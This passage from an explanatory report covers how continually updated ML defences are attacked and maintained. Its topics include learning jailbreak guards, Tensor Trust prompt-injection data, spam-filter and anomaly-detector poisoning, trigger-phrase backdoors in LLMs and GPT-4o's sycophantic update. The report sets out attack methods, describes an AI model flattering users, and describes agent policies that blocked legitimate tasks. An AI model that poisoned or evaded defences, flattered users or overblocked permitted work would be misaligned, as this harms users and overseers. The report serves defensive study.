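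Another approach is to learn from any unfamiliar prompt. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small guard classifier that measures how far each prompt lies from the average safe prompt or the average unsafe prompt in its training data, whichever is nearer. It flags a prompt if this distance is greater than it is for 99% of the training prompts, and it updates itself on each flagged prompt. In tests with 50 new attacks of each of ten jailbreak types, the guard typically reached its best detection rate after two updates, but it took longer for attacks written in Zulu or in an encoded form.

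Those tests used only the 992 of the 1,050 first-stage jailbreaks that the guard had flagged as unfamiliar, so the result shows only how quickly the guard learns from attacks it detects. Yang and colleagues had also used more than 17,000 other jailbreaks to train it to recognise unfamiliar prompts, so it may do less well on an attack that resembles none of them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) raises the related objection that a harmful prompt that looks like ordinary traffic may never trigger an update.

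One remedy is to let a second detector correct the first. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that checks both the prompt and the answer. If the prompt check allows a jailbreak but the answer check catches it, the system stores the prompt for a later update. The second check adds little if both detectors miss the same attacks. The system also searches regularly for new papers on jailbreaks, so it can learn about some attacks before anyone tries them on it.

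### What players did after a break-in

These experiments replay collections of attacks, whereas *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied people who were attacking and repairing defences at the same time. Its data come from Tensor Trust, an online game in which a language model guards each player's virtual bank account. The player writes the model's instructions and chooses an access code. Other players try to write text that makes the model reply "access granted", and they take part of the balance if they succeed.

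The data cover 563,349 attacks between June 2023 and February 2024. The game showed players every attack on their account in full, along with the model's reply and the result, so players who came back to look had none of the detection problems described above.

Only 21% of the 12,531 break-ins led the owner to change their defence within a week. Owners returned within a week after only 27% of the break-ins. When they did return, 32% had changed their defence within an hour of the break-in and 78% within a week.

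To see whether the changes worked, Chen and colleagues grouped near-identical attack texts into families. In 218 cases, the same family attacked an account both before and after its owner changed the defence. The attacks' success rate in these cases fell from 54% before the change to 24% after it. Against other players over the same periods, the same families' success rate fell only from 30% to 28%, so the attacks had not stopped working everywhere.

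The size of the improvement depends on how similar two texts must be to count as the same attack:

| Texts counted as the same attack | Fall in success, relative to other players |
|---|---|
| Identical texts only | 47 percentage points |
| Very similar texts | 38 points |
| Similar texts (the main measure) | 24.5 points |
| Loosely similar texts | 16.5 points |

The players' changes seem to have protected them best against the exact text that had beaten them, and less well against reworded versions. The comparison is rough because each row uses a somewhat different set of break-ins. Players also chose whether and when to change their defences, and attackers chose whether to return, so the changes in defence may not explain all of the fall.

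The game's records helped attackers too. When an attack beat a player, that player used it against someone else within a week 10.0% of the time. The rate was only 0.03% for attacks that were circulating among similar players at the same time but had not reached that player. Of the reuse in the first two weeks, 81% happened on the first day. Texts that players had received before first using them made up 9% of attacks but 23% of successful ones.

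Nearly all the copying came from people who were already attacking others. Only six of the 3,244 attackers began with a text they had received. The game also rewarded attacks, whereas a company whose email filter fails has little reason to attack another company. Victims therefore probably copy attacks less often outside the game, but a published report of an attack can reach people who want to use it.

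Chen and colleagues suggest describing an attack's technique without giving its full text, or releasing the text only after the victim has repaired the defence. They present these as ideas to test, since a vaguer report might slow the repair. Where one company runs the defence for everyone, people can send the full attack to that company alone. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, for example, aims to give people one legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. It also tests whether the company's monitoring detects weaknesses.

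The language models in Tensor Trust date from 2023, and most accounts used GPT-3.5 Turbo. Current models resist many of these attacks, so the success rates are weak evidence about today's systems. The findings about people, such as how many owners never returned, depend less on the model.

### Remembering earlier queries

Goodfellow's memorisation defence rejects only exact repeats, but other stateful defences can act before an attack succeeds by looking for signs that someone is searching for one. Researchers first developed them for image classifiers, where an attacker typically sends many slightly different versions of one picture. The defence flags a user whose new image is too similar to an earlier one. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that this is harder with language models, because attackers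 can reword a request freely, many honest users ask similar things, and one attacker can spread queries over many accounts. They found that clustering-based memory stopped standard iterative attacks but was not enough once attackers adapted to it.

### Remembering earlier attacks

A defence can also store successful attacks and use them to recognise later ones. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for AI agents without retraining them. After each task, a language model judge reads the full record of what the agent did. If the judge finds that the agent did something harmful, the system stores the record and writes a policy, a short rule covering when it applies, which warning signs to check for and how to respond.

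The system arranges its policies in a tree, with general rules above specific ones. Before each new task, it selects up to three policies that best match the request and adds them, along with the general rules above them, to the agent's instructions. A fix can therefore be ready for the next task without a training run.

Le and colleagues tested it against two automated jailbreaking systems, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, that kept revising their prompts in response to the defended agent's answers. The table shows attack success rates:

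| Model and attack | No defence | Best of four other defences | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo | 98% | 80% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, X-Teaming | 50% | 35% | 8% |
| GLM 5.2, AutoDAN-Turbo | 30% | 23% | 7% |
| GLM 5.2, X-Teaming | 16% | 10% | 9% |
| Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo | 19% | 12% | 10% |
| Kimi K3, X-Teaming | 28% | 14% | 11% |

The defence made large gains on DeepSeek. On the other two models, which resisted the attacks better to begin with, it beat the best alternative by less than four percentage points in three of the four tests.

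Both storing attacks and generalising from them helped the defence. On DeepSeek, giving the agent stored examples of past attacks reduced AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 98% to 42%. Turning the examples into policies reduced it to 28%, and arranging the policies in a tree reduced it to 18%.

One experiment measured the benefit of continued learning by running X-Teaming against GLM 5.2 with two copies of the memory, one frozen after the first 100 harmful requests and one that kept learning. Over the whole run, the attack succeeded on 23.4% of requests with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen memory and 9.4% with the memory that kept learning. The frozen memory achieved about 70% of the full reduction. The benefit of continued learning probably depends on how much the attacks change, and here one attacking system produced all of them.

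The memory starts empty, so the first attacks tend to succeed. In a run of 100 harmful requests to DeepSeek, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 10, and the earliest successes came before the defence had learned any policies. The successful attacks took a median of 11.5 rounds of revision, compared with three against the undefended agent. A provider could fill the memory in advance with policies from known attacks, but Le and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may still work less well against attacks unlike those it has learned from.

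The effect on legitimate work was small in most tests. The largest loss was on the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents help with harmful activities. The agent's score on those tasks fell from 67.3% to 63.1%. Some of them included a step that looked harmful by itself, such as paying an investigator through a site on the dark web. The judge marked these tasks as harmful, and the resulting policies blocked similar legitimate tasks.

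The opposite mistake would be harder to discover. If the judge classifies a harmful action as acceptable, the system stores nothing and the same attack can succeed again. In these experiments, the judge was the same language model as the agent, so an attack that led the agent to treat its actions as legitimate might also mislead the judge. Le and colleagues did not test how a better judge would change the results. The two jailbreaking systems were designed to get harmful answers from the agent, not to hide them from the judge.

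## How can attackers exploit the updates themselves?

An update needs new data, and for most deployed systems that data comes from users, some of whom are attackers. When a provider retrains its spam filter on recent mail, spammers have written part of the training data. They can't change the filter's parameters directly, but they can influence them by sending messages and waiting for the next retraining. A filter that retrains every week gives them a new chance to do this every week, while a static model gives them none after deployment because it has stopped learning.

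Users often supply the labels as well. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), a review of their own and others' attacks, Huang, Joseph and colleagues note that people who filter their own mail have little reason to mislabel it, but a webmail service open to everyone has malicious users who may do so on purpose. A spammer could open a hundred accounts, send spam to all of them and mark it as legitimate.

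Some attackers may be able to poison the training data directly, without going through users' data. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on the automated systems that companies use to train and release models, cites IBM research on several widely used platforms, including Azure Machine Learning and Google Cloud Vertex AI, where an attacker with valid login details could do this.

### A dictionary sent as spam

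In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. Their attacker wanted the filter to block so much legitimate mail that people would switch it off and see all the spam.

The attacker sends messages that contain an entire dictionary. These messages are spam, and the filter's owner correctly labels them as spam. SpamBayes gives each word a raw score of

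s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. A score near 1 is evidence of spam. Suppose the training data hold 5,000 messages of each kind, and 100 dictionary messages then arrive:

| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam messages with it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 1,000 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
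| Rare word | 5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

The example ignores that SpamBayes also moves the scores of rarely seen words towards a neutral value. The common word's score hardly changes, because the filter has plenty of other evidence about it. The rare word goes from a sign of legitimate mail to a strong sign of spam. Huang and colleagues point out that the next email will probably contain several rare words, even though any particular one is unlikely to appear.

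The best practical version of the attack used the 90,000 most common words from online discussion groups, which include slang and misspellings that dictionaries lack. When attack messages made up 1% of 10,000 training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack was larger than 1% suggests because the messages were so long. At 2% of the training messages, the attack messages contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

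Nelson and colleagues also tested a less conspicuous attack, aimed at a single email. For example, a contractor who wants a customer to miss a rival's bid could send the customer spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its employees. The filter then learns to treat those names as signs of spam. With 300 attack messages and a training set of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target email changed its classification 60% of the time. A well-informed attacker could keep the email out of the inbox 90% of the time.

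### Moving an average

Many security systems learn what normal activity looks like and flag whatever differs from it. They need regular updates because normal activity changes. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out how far an attacker can move one of the simplest such detectors, which compares each new input with a running average.

Suppose a website's detector tracks the size of incoming requests. The average is 100 kilobytes, and the detector flags any request more than 20 kilobytes away from it. After accepting a request of size x, it updates the average:

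new average = old average + (x − old average) / n

With n = 1,000, each request has a weight of one thousandth. An attacker has an exploit that needs a 140-kilobyte request, which the detector would flag. They first send a harmless request of 120 kilobytes, the largest the detector will accept. The average rises by 20/1,000, to 100.02 kilobytes, so the next request can be 120.02 kilobytes. After 1,000 requests, each as large as the detector allows at the time, the average is 120 kilobytes and the detector accepts the exploit.

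The detector could instead keep its whole history, so that n grows and each new request counts for less. Let D be the distance the average has to move, divided by the detector's tolerance of 20 kilobytes. With a fixed n the attacker needs n × D requests. With the whole history, starting from n requests, they need at least n × (e^D − 1), which grows exponentially:

| Size of exploit | D | Requests needed, fixed n | Requests needed, whole history | Share of traffic needed, fixed n |
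|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 KB | 1 | 1,000 | 1,718 | 50% |
| 180 KB | 3 | 3,000 | 19,086 | 75% |
| 220 KB | 5 | 5,000 | 147,413 | 83% |

Keeping all the old data makes a detector much safer against large shifts, but the detector then follows legitimate changes more and more slowly, and following them was the reason for updating it. Kloft and Laskov looked for a compromise by changing which old data to discard. Discarding at random did not help, and neither did discarding the item most similar to the new one.

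The two middle columns assume that the attacker sends all the traffic. Normally honest requests arrive too, and they pull the average back. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the traffic, their requests push the average up at a rate proportional to ν, while honest requests pull it down at a rate proportional to (1 − ν) × D. The average settles where the two balance, at

D = ν / (1 − ν)

The last column of the table comes from this formula. An attacker with 10% of the traffic can move the average by only about 2.2 kilobytes in expectation, no matter how long the attack lasts.

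Real exploits can lie much closer to normal traffic than the ones in the table. Kloft and Laskov used recorded web requests and 20 kinds of exploit disguised to resemble them, and calculated that an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. When they simulated the attack for an exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. How much protection this gives depends on how busy the site is. To supply 15% of the traffic, an attacker has to send about 176 requests a day to a site that gets 1,000 honest ones, and about 1.8 million to a site that gets ten million.

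This argument has a gap, because as the average rises, the detector starts to reject small honest requests, which then no longer pull the average back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that returns the detector to an earlier safe version and pauses updates for a while if the false alarm rate passes a limit. With a limit of 0.5% and an attacker who has 10% of the traffic, the largest expected value of D rises only from 0.111 to 0.117. But an attacker who can deliberately cause false alarms could use this rule to stop the detector from updating, which would make it a static target.

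### Three weeks of extra traffic

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked a more complicated detector in the same gradual way. The detector looks for floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a victim's computers. It uses principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a network's traffic, then flags traffic that doesn't fit them. An attacker who plans a flood along one route first adds irregular extra traffic to that route, so the detector learns to treat large swings there as normal.

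The researchers used data from Abilene, an American research network, and retrained the detector every week:

| Extra traffic before the flood | Floods missed |
|---|---|
| None | 3.67% |
| 10% more, for one week | 28% |
| About 18% more, for one week | 50% |
| Growing by 5% a week, for three weeks | 50% |
| Growing by 15% a week, for three weeks | Over 70% |

Before each retraining, the detector removed any data it had flagged in the previous week. On the slower schedules, this removed only about 5% of the attacker's traffic. Each week's detector filtered the training data for the next, and each accepted slightly more than the last. The self-trained jailbreak detector described earlier has the same weakness.

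The three-week results come from simulated traffic. The real Abilene traffic changed so much from week to week that the detector was unreliable even without an attack, so the exact percentages are doubtful for a real network. These changes also suggest that a slow attack could easily pass for drift. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) had already tested one obvious fix in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, and found that giving the detector more patterns did not protect it.

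### What went wrong with Tay?

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016, is often cited as a model that its users corrupted. It soon began to post racist messages, and according to the BBC's *Tay*, Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours. Most retellings overstate how certain it is that this was poisoning.

Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, but didn't identify it. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reported that users had prompted some of the tweets by asking Tay to repeat their words, while others were Tay's own. PCWorld added that many people believed Tay also learned the phrases it repeated. A Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek only that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills".

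If Tay only repeated text on request, its parameters need not have changed, and a static chatbot with the same feature would have failed in the same way. If it learned phrases from users and later used them with other people, then users did poison it. The offensive tweets that nobody dictated are consistent with poisoning, but they could also have come from Tay's original training data or from earlier messages in the same conversation. Tay is therefore weak evidence about poisoned updates, although it is good evidence that hostile users can ruin a public system within a day.

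### Does a bigger model need more poison?

Developers train large language models partly on text from the web, where anyone can publish. An attacker's documents make up a smaller share of a larger training set, so it seemed reasonable to expect larger models to be harder to poison. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

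Researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase came just before meaningless text. At every model size, about 250 of these documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input, while 100 were not reliably enough. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

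This looks inconsistent with Kloft and Laskov's result, where the attacker's share of the data limits the attack's effect. The results probably differ because honest requests offset the attacker's effect on an average, but honest documents can't offset what a model learns about a trigger phrase they never contain. The rare words in SpamBayes were vulnerable for a similar reason. A defender who limits attackers to a small share of the data may therefore be safe against a general shift in the model's behaviour but still exposed to a hidden trigger.

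Producing gibberish is fairly harmless, and the study does not establish whether a fixed number of documents would be enough for more complicated behaviour or for models as large as today's best. The study concerns initial training, not updates. But a developer who collects fresh web text for each new version gives the attacker another opportunity with each collection, and documents missed by one collection can stay online for the next.

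### Making a defence block legitimate users

If a defence learns from attacks, attackers can also use it to harm the people it protects. Huang and colleagues describe an early case, the "allergy attacks" that Chung and Mok developed against Autograph, a system that generates rules for blocking computer worms. Autograph detects computers that behave as if infected, analyses their traffic, and blocks similar traffic. The attacker scans the network so that Autograph flags their computer as infected, then sends traffic that imitates ordinary requests to a service. Autograph generates a rule against this traffic, which also blocks the service's real users.

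Rapid response for language models could be vulnerable to the same attack. Suppose someone wants a medical chatbot to stop answering nurses' questions about drug doses. They write jailbreaks that look like such questions and make sure the monitoring catches one. Peng and colleagues' method then generates similar attacks from it to train the guard classifier. If those attacks keep the medical wording, the classifier may learn to treat that wording as a sign of attack. Training it on harmless prompts as well reduces the danger, but only if those prompts include plenty of questions from nurses.

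Agents that remember past attacks have a similar problem. In Le and colleagues' tests, the judge misclassified some harmless tasks as harmful, and the resulting policies blocked similar legitimate work. An attacker who knew how the judge worked could submit such tasks on purpose. The damage would be worse if many customers shared one memory, because one account could create policies that applied to all of them.

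In these attacks, the attacker intends to be caught so that the defender responds by adopting a bad rule. The faster and more automatic that response is, the less chance anyone has to notice the problem.

### What a new version reveals

An attacker who sees a model before and after an update can learn from the difference. With the running average, one subtraction is enough. The update formula rearranges to

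x = old average + n × (new average − old average)

If n is 1,000 and the average moves from 100 to 100.015 kilobytes, the last request was 115 kilobytes. When many requests go into one update, the same calculation gives only their average.

Neural networks don't allow such an exact calculation, but they leak information too. In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (2020), Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that comparing versions of a language model from before and after an update could reveal detailed information about the text added to its training data. That is a privacy problem if the new text came from users' messages. Huang and colleagues also raise the possibility that an attacker who contributes some of the training data could choose it to expose other people's data.

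The difference also shows what the defender knows. If a spammer sees that the new filter penalises "invoice" and "meeting" but not fake quoted replies, they know which trick the provider has noticed and which still works. White-box access makes this easy, but someone with only black-box access can send the same few hundred test messages before and after each update and see which verdicts change. People who attack ordinary software have long compared a patched program with the old one to find the flaw the patch repairs, then exploited that flaw against people who haven't installed the patch. Cylance's home edition, which went without the fix for weeks, would have been a suitable target.

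Releasing changes in larger, less frequent batches makes the comparison less informative. The provider can also train with differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to limit how much any single record can affect the result. This limits both what an attacker can learn about one record and how much harm one poisoned record can do. The protection weakens as the attacker adds more records, and the noise usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

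### Protection and its price

The most direct protection is to filter the training data. Nelson and colleagues trained small test filters with and without each new message and rejected any message that made the results much worse. This caught every dictionary-attack message and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the attack that targets a single future email, because that attack doesn't visibly worsen the filtering of mail the defender already has.

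Screening the training data also removes useful messages. Huang and colleagues report a test in which a spam filter trained on 1,000 unscreened messages correctly classified 98% of legitimate mail and 80% of spam. After screening, it correctly classified 87% of spam but only 95% of legitimate mail, so its errors on legitimate mail more than doubled. The defender also has to train several extra models for each message it screens.

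Another approach leaves the bad data in and uses a method that extreme values can't move far. The average of 99, 100, 100, 101 and 100,000 is 20,080, but the median is 100. Rubinstein and colleagues rebuilt their network detector around measures like the median. They report that poisoning then had little effect on what the detector learned, and that it performed almost as well as the original when there was no attack. The calculations are harder, and the detector relies on approximations. A method that ignores unusual data will also be slow to accept a real change while it is still rare.

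Trusted labels, which come from analysts instead of users or the model, stop attackers from marking spam as legitimate. They cost money, and waiting for them limits the benefit of frequent retraining, as in the earlier malware example. They don't prevent the dictionary attack, because its messages were already labeled correctly.

Limiting each source's influence makes it more expensive to supply a large share of the data. Suppose a provider takes at most one training message a week from each account and has 10,000 honest accounts. An attacker would need about 1,111 accounts to control 10% of the training data, which would cost $1,111 at the earlier price of $1 each. That may deter a small spammer but not a criminal group. Supplying 250 documents from 250 accounts would cost only $250. The limit also means the filter learns little from people who receive a lot of mail, so it will probably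 serve them less well.

Before releasing an update, the provider can compare it with the current version on a set of test messages. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes approval procedures that combine automatic tests with human review, and version records that let engineers return to an earlier model. A test would easily reveal a filter that misclassifies 36% of legitimate mail, but would probably miss one that blocks a single company's bids or responds to a secret phrase. The test messages must also come from a source attackers can't reach. If the provider never changes them, they go out of date, but if it refreshes them from recent mail, attackers can poison the test as well.

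Testing is easier if the provider waits before learning from new data. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to measure the false alarm rate reliably. But in the earlier example, where a spammer sends 100 messages an hour, a 24-hour wait would let through 2,400 messages on top of the original 8,000, an increase of 30%. The provider can reduce this number by immediately blocking the exact messages that an analyst has confirmed as spam and delaying only the general retraining. The spammer can then get around the block by rewording the messages, so most of the protection still arrives a day late.

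A day's delay also does little against an attacker who works gradually over three weeks. If the provider compares each new version only with the previous one, every change looks small. Comparing it with a version from several months ago would reveal the total change, but that would include ordinary drift, and someone would have to work out which part came from an attacker.

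## What does a changing system cost in testing, reliability and oversight?

Engineers need to compare a new version with older ones even if nobody has poisoned the data, because a test result holds only for the version tested. Retraining can change every parameter at once. A filter that wrongly blocked 0.1% of legitimate mail last month may block a larger or smaller share this month, and engineers can't tell which from the old result.

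After each update, the provider therefore has to measure accuracy again, count the errors for each group of users, and rerun the known attacks. It also has to search for new attacks, which takes a lot of work and is easy to skip. Without such a search, KataGo's developers could have thought the cyclic attack was fixed in May 2023. Other software that uses the model's scores needs checking too. If the mail system quarantines everything that scores above 8, a general shift in scores will change what it quarantines.

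Detecting rare faults requires large tests. If an update wrongly blocks one in 1,000 messages from hospitals, engineers have to test about 3,000 hospital messages to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Frequent updates also increase the risk that a fault gets past the tests. If each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests miss, a provider that updates weekly has about a 65% chance of releasing at least one in a year. Updating less often would create fewer opportunities for such faults, but each update would then change more and might be riskier.

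### Better on average, worse for some

A regression is an error that a new version makes on an input the old version handled correctly. Overall accuracy can hide regressions, because it reflects only the difference between the errors an update fixes and the ones it adds. Suppose a provider tests two versions of its spam filter on the same 10,000 messages:

| Customers | Messages | Old filter's errors | New filter's errors |
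|---|---|---|---|
| Those who write in English | 9,000 | 450 (5%) | 270 (3%) |
| Those who write in Welsh | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 130 (13%) |
| All | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 400 (4%) |

The new filter raises accuracy from 95% to 96%, but it makes 2.6 times as many errors for Welsh-speaking customers as the old one did. At least 80 of its 400 errors, and possibly all of them, are regressions, meaning cases the old filter got right.

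Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call regressions "negative flips" and measure them as a share of all test inputs. To reduce them, they train the new model to match the old one's outputs, with extra weight on examples the old model got right. This is a problem for security because the new model will probably share more of the old one's weaknesses, making old attacks more likely to work on it.

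Regressions can also mislead people who have learned when to trust a system. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed that updating to a more accurate model can make a team of person and model perform worse, because the new errors occur where the person has stopped checking. They added a penalty for new errors to training, which can reduce accuracy somewhat.

When there are only two possible answers, engineers can count regressions by labelling only the messages on which the old and new versions disagree. If the new filter fixes 300 errors and adds 200, they label 500 messages instead of 10,000. At a minute each, this takes about eight hours instead of 167. A provider that updates weekly still needs a day of someone's time every week, and this method doesn't reveal errors that both versions make.

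### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, even though no attacker was involved.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an additional reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

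OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good. The company had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions.

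The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it counted thumbs-up ratings, as did the new training reward. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, sycophancy would raise both the test score and the reward.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable. Some users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

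OpenAI had already published a specification that its models should not be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, block releases over behavioural problems even when the figures looked good, and announce both small and large updates. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early.

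Testing each change separately could not have ruled out this kind of fault. Five changes can each be included or left out, giving 32 combinations, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical as more are added. OpenAI did test the final combination but didn't measure the behaviour that went wrong.

### Accuracy, robustness and computing

Some updates make a model harder to deceive but less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of a classifier that tells wolves from huskies. If the wolves in its training photographs usually stand in snow, it may learn to treat snow as a sign of a wolf. An attacker can then add a snowy pattern to a picture of a husky so that the model classifies it as a wolf. Training the model to ignore snow prevents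 this attack but also removes a usually reliable clue.

The same thing can happen with the spam filter. Its developers could forbid negative weights, so that no word makes a message look safer. Engineers call such a filter a monotonic classifier, and Hoffman reports that Microsoft's antivirus service used three of them alongside other defences. The advert padded with "meeting", "invoice" and "thanks" would score 6.0 again and be blocked. But the filter would also block a competition organiser's genuine email containing the same six words. The original filter would have scored that email 3.5 and delivered it.

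Whether robustness is worth a loss of reliability depends on how common attacks are. Hoffman imagines one self-driving car that crashes once in a million miles and another that is harder to deceive but crashes once in 100,000. Even if the second resisted every attack, it would be safer only if attacks on the first caused more than nine extra crashes per million miles.

In cyber defence, both kinds of error can let an attacker in. Hoffman notes that training a detector on disguised malware traffic may make it worse at catching undisguised malware traffic. A vendor that retrains one detector on data from all its customers makes this trade-off for all of them. An update that suits businesses facing common malware could expose a government network to a skilled attacker.

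In the Morphence tests, adversarial training lowered the fixed model's accuracy on ordinary inputs by nine percentage points, while OpenAI reported no such loss for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Changing a model also takes computing power. KataGo's routine training used 8,000 GPU-days in five months, which would cost about $384,000 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Finding attacks to train against can take far more computing power than the training itself, as it did in the nine-round KataGo experiment. A pool of models also takes more computing power to run. Morphence, for example, puts every input through all ten of its models.

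### A forecast about states

The earlier CSET report *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021) argued that defences that keep learning could make competition between states less stable. Hoffman called this forecast "necessarily speculative" and presented it as a possible worst case. It assumes that leading states will come to rely on automated learning defences, and that those defences will still have the weaknesses researchers have found so far.

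An attacker who wants to deceive such a defence needs to know how it works. If the defence isn't on sale, the attacker may have to break into its developers' network, long before any conflict, to steal the model or plant a flaw in it. The defender has a similar incentive, because if no model can resist every deception, the best preparation may be to break into the adversary's network and learn which deception it is planning. Neither side can easily tell whether an intruder is gathering information or preparing an attack, so each may respond to the other's precautions with more intrusions.

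Frequent updates could make a crisis more dangerous. A state may have spent months preparing an attack on one version of a defence, and the next update could make that attack useless. Hoffman suggests that this would tempt the state to use the attack while it still works.

Hoffman also gives reasons to doubt this argument. Cyber operations have rarely provoked forceful responses, and some scholars think the time needed to prepare an attack helps stability, because a state can't retaliate immediately. If machine-learning security matures as cryptography did, defenders will have less need to spy on attackers, although attackers will have more reason to sabotage defences early. If it doesn't mature, attackers may not need to break in early. The argument is about incentives, and Hoffman cites no crisis caused by a learning defence.

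### Approving changes to medical devices

Regulators usually assess a product before it goes on sale, so they need a way to handle products that change afterwards. In the United States, manufacturers can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain future changes to a device when they seek approval for the device itself. They do this through a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022.

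The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain for devices that use AI. The manufacturer describes each planned change, how it will make and test the change, and the benefits and risks, including how the changes affect one another. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The guidance, which the FDA (2025) reissued in August 2025, is not legally binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an approved plan can break the law.

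The guidance recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version, so that small losses can't add up unnoticed. The test data must be separate from the training data, and the tests should cover the whole device, not only the part that changed. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem, it must record the failure and leave the change out.

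The FDA will consider plans for automatic model updates, but it suggests that manufacturers limit how far those updates can go. It also wants plans to contain a small number of specific changes that manufacturers can test. This approach suits routine retraining on new scans better than an urgent response to an unexpected attack. A manufacturer could plan to retrain on new kinds of altered image, but it can hardly specify a defence that has yet to be developed.

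The FDA had authorised around 107 devices with predetermined change control plans by about mid-2025, according to Citeline's *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices*. Other countries may follow, since the IMDRF, an international group of regulators, has published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

Generative AI, which produces text or images, fits this system less well. The FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate medical devices that use it. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that current rules call for new checks when a manufacturer changes a device's design, but that a generative system's performance may drift without any distinct change. The FDA suggested repeating benchmark tests at intervals and having clinicians review samples of the output. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach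 for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* adds that manufacturers may have to monitor the general-purpose model their product is built on, which another company may control.

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the agency has been reluctant to make that trade in the past. The proposals were for discussion, and comments closed in October 2026.

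### "Substantial modification" in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. A provider must show that a system meets them before releasing it, and again after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

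A security update could be hard to classify under the EU AI Act. The Act's requirements cover accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so unplanned retraining that makes a lending model harder to deceive but less accurate might count as a substantial modification. Article 96 requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on the subject, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the Commission's AI Office was still developing them.

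A third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system may take on the provider's duties, according to datalawgy in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A bank that retrains a lending model it bought could therefore become responsible for showing that the model complies.

The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of how people use them, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by product-safety law, as Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* explains.

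### Contesting a random decision

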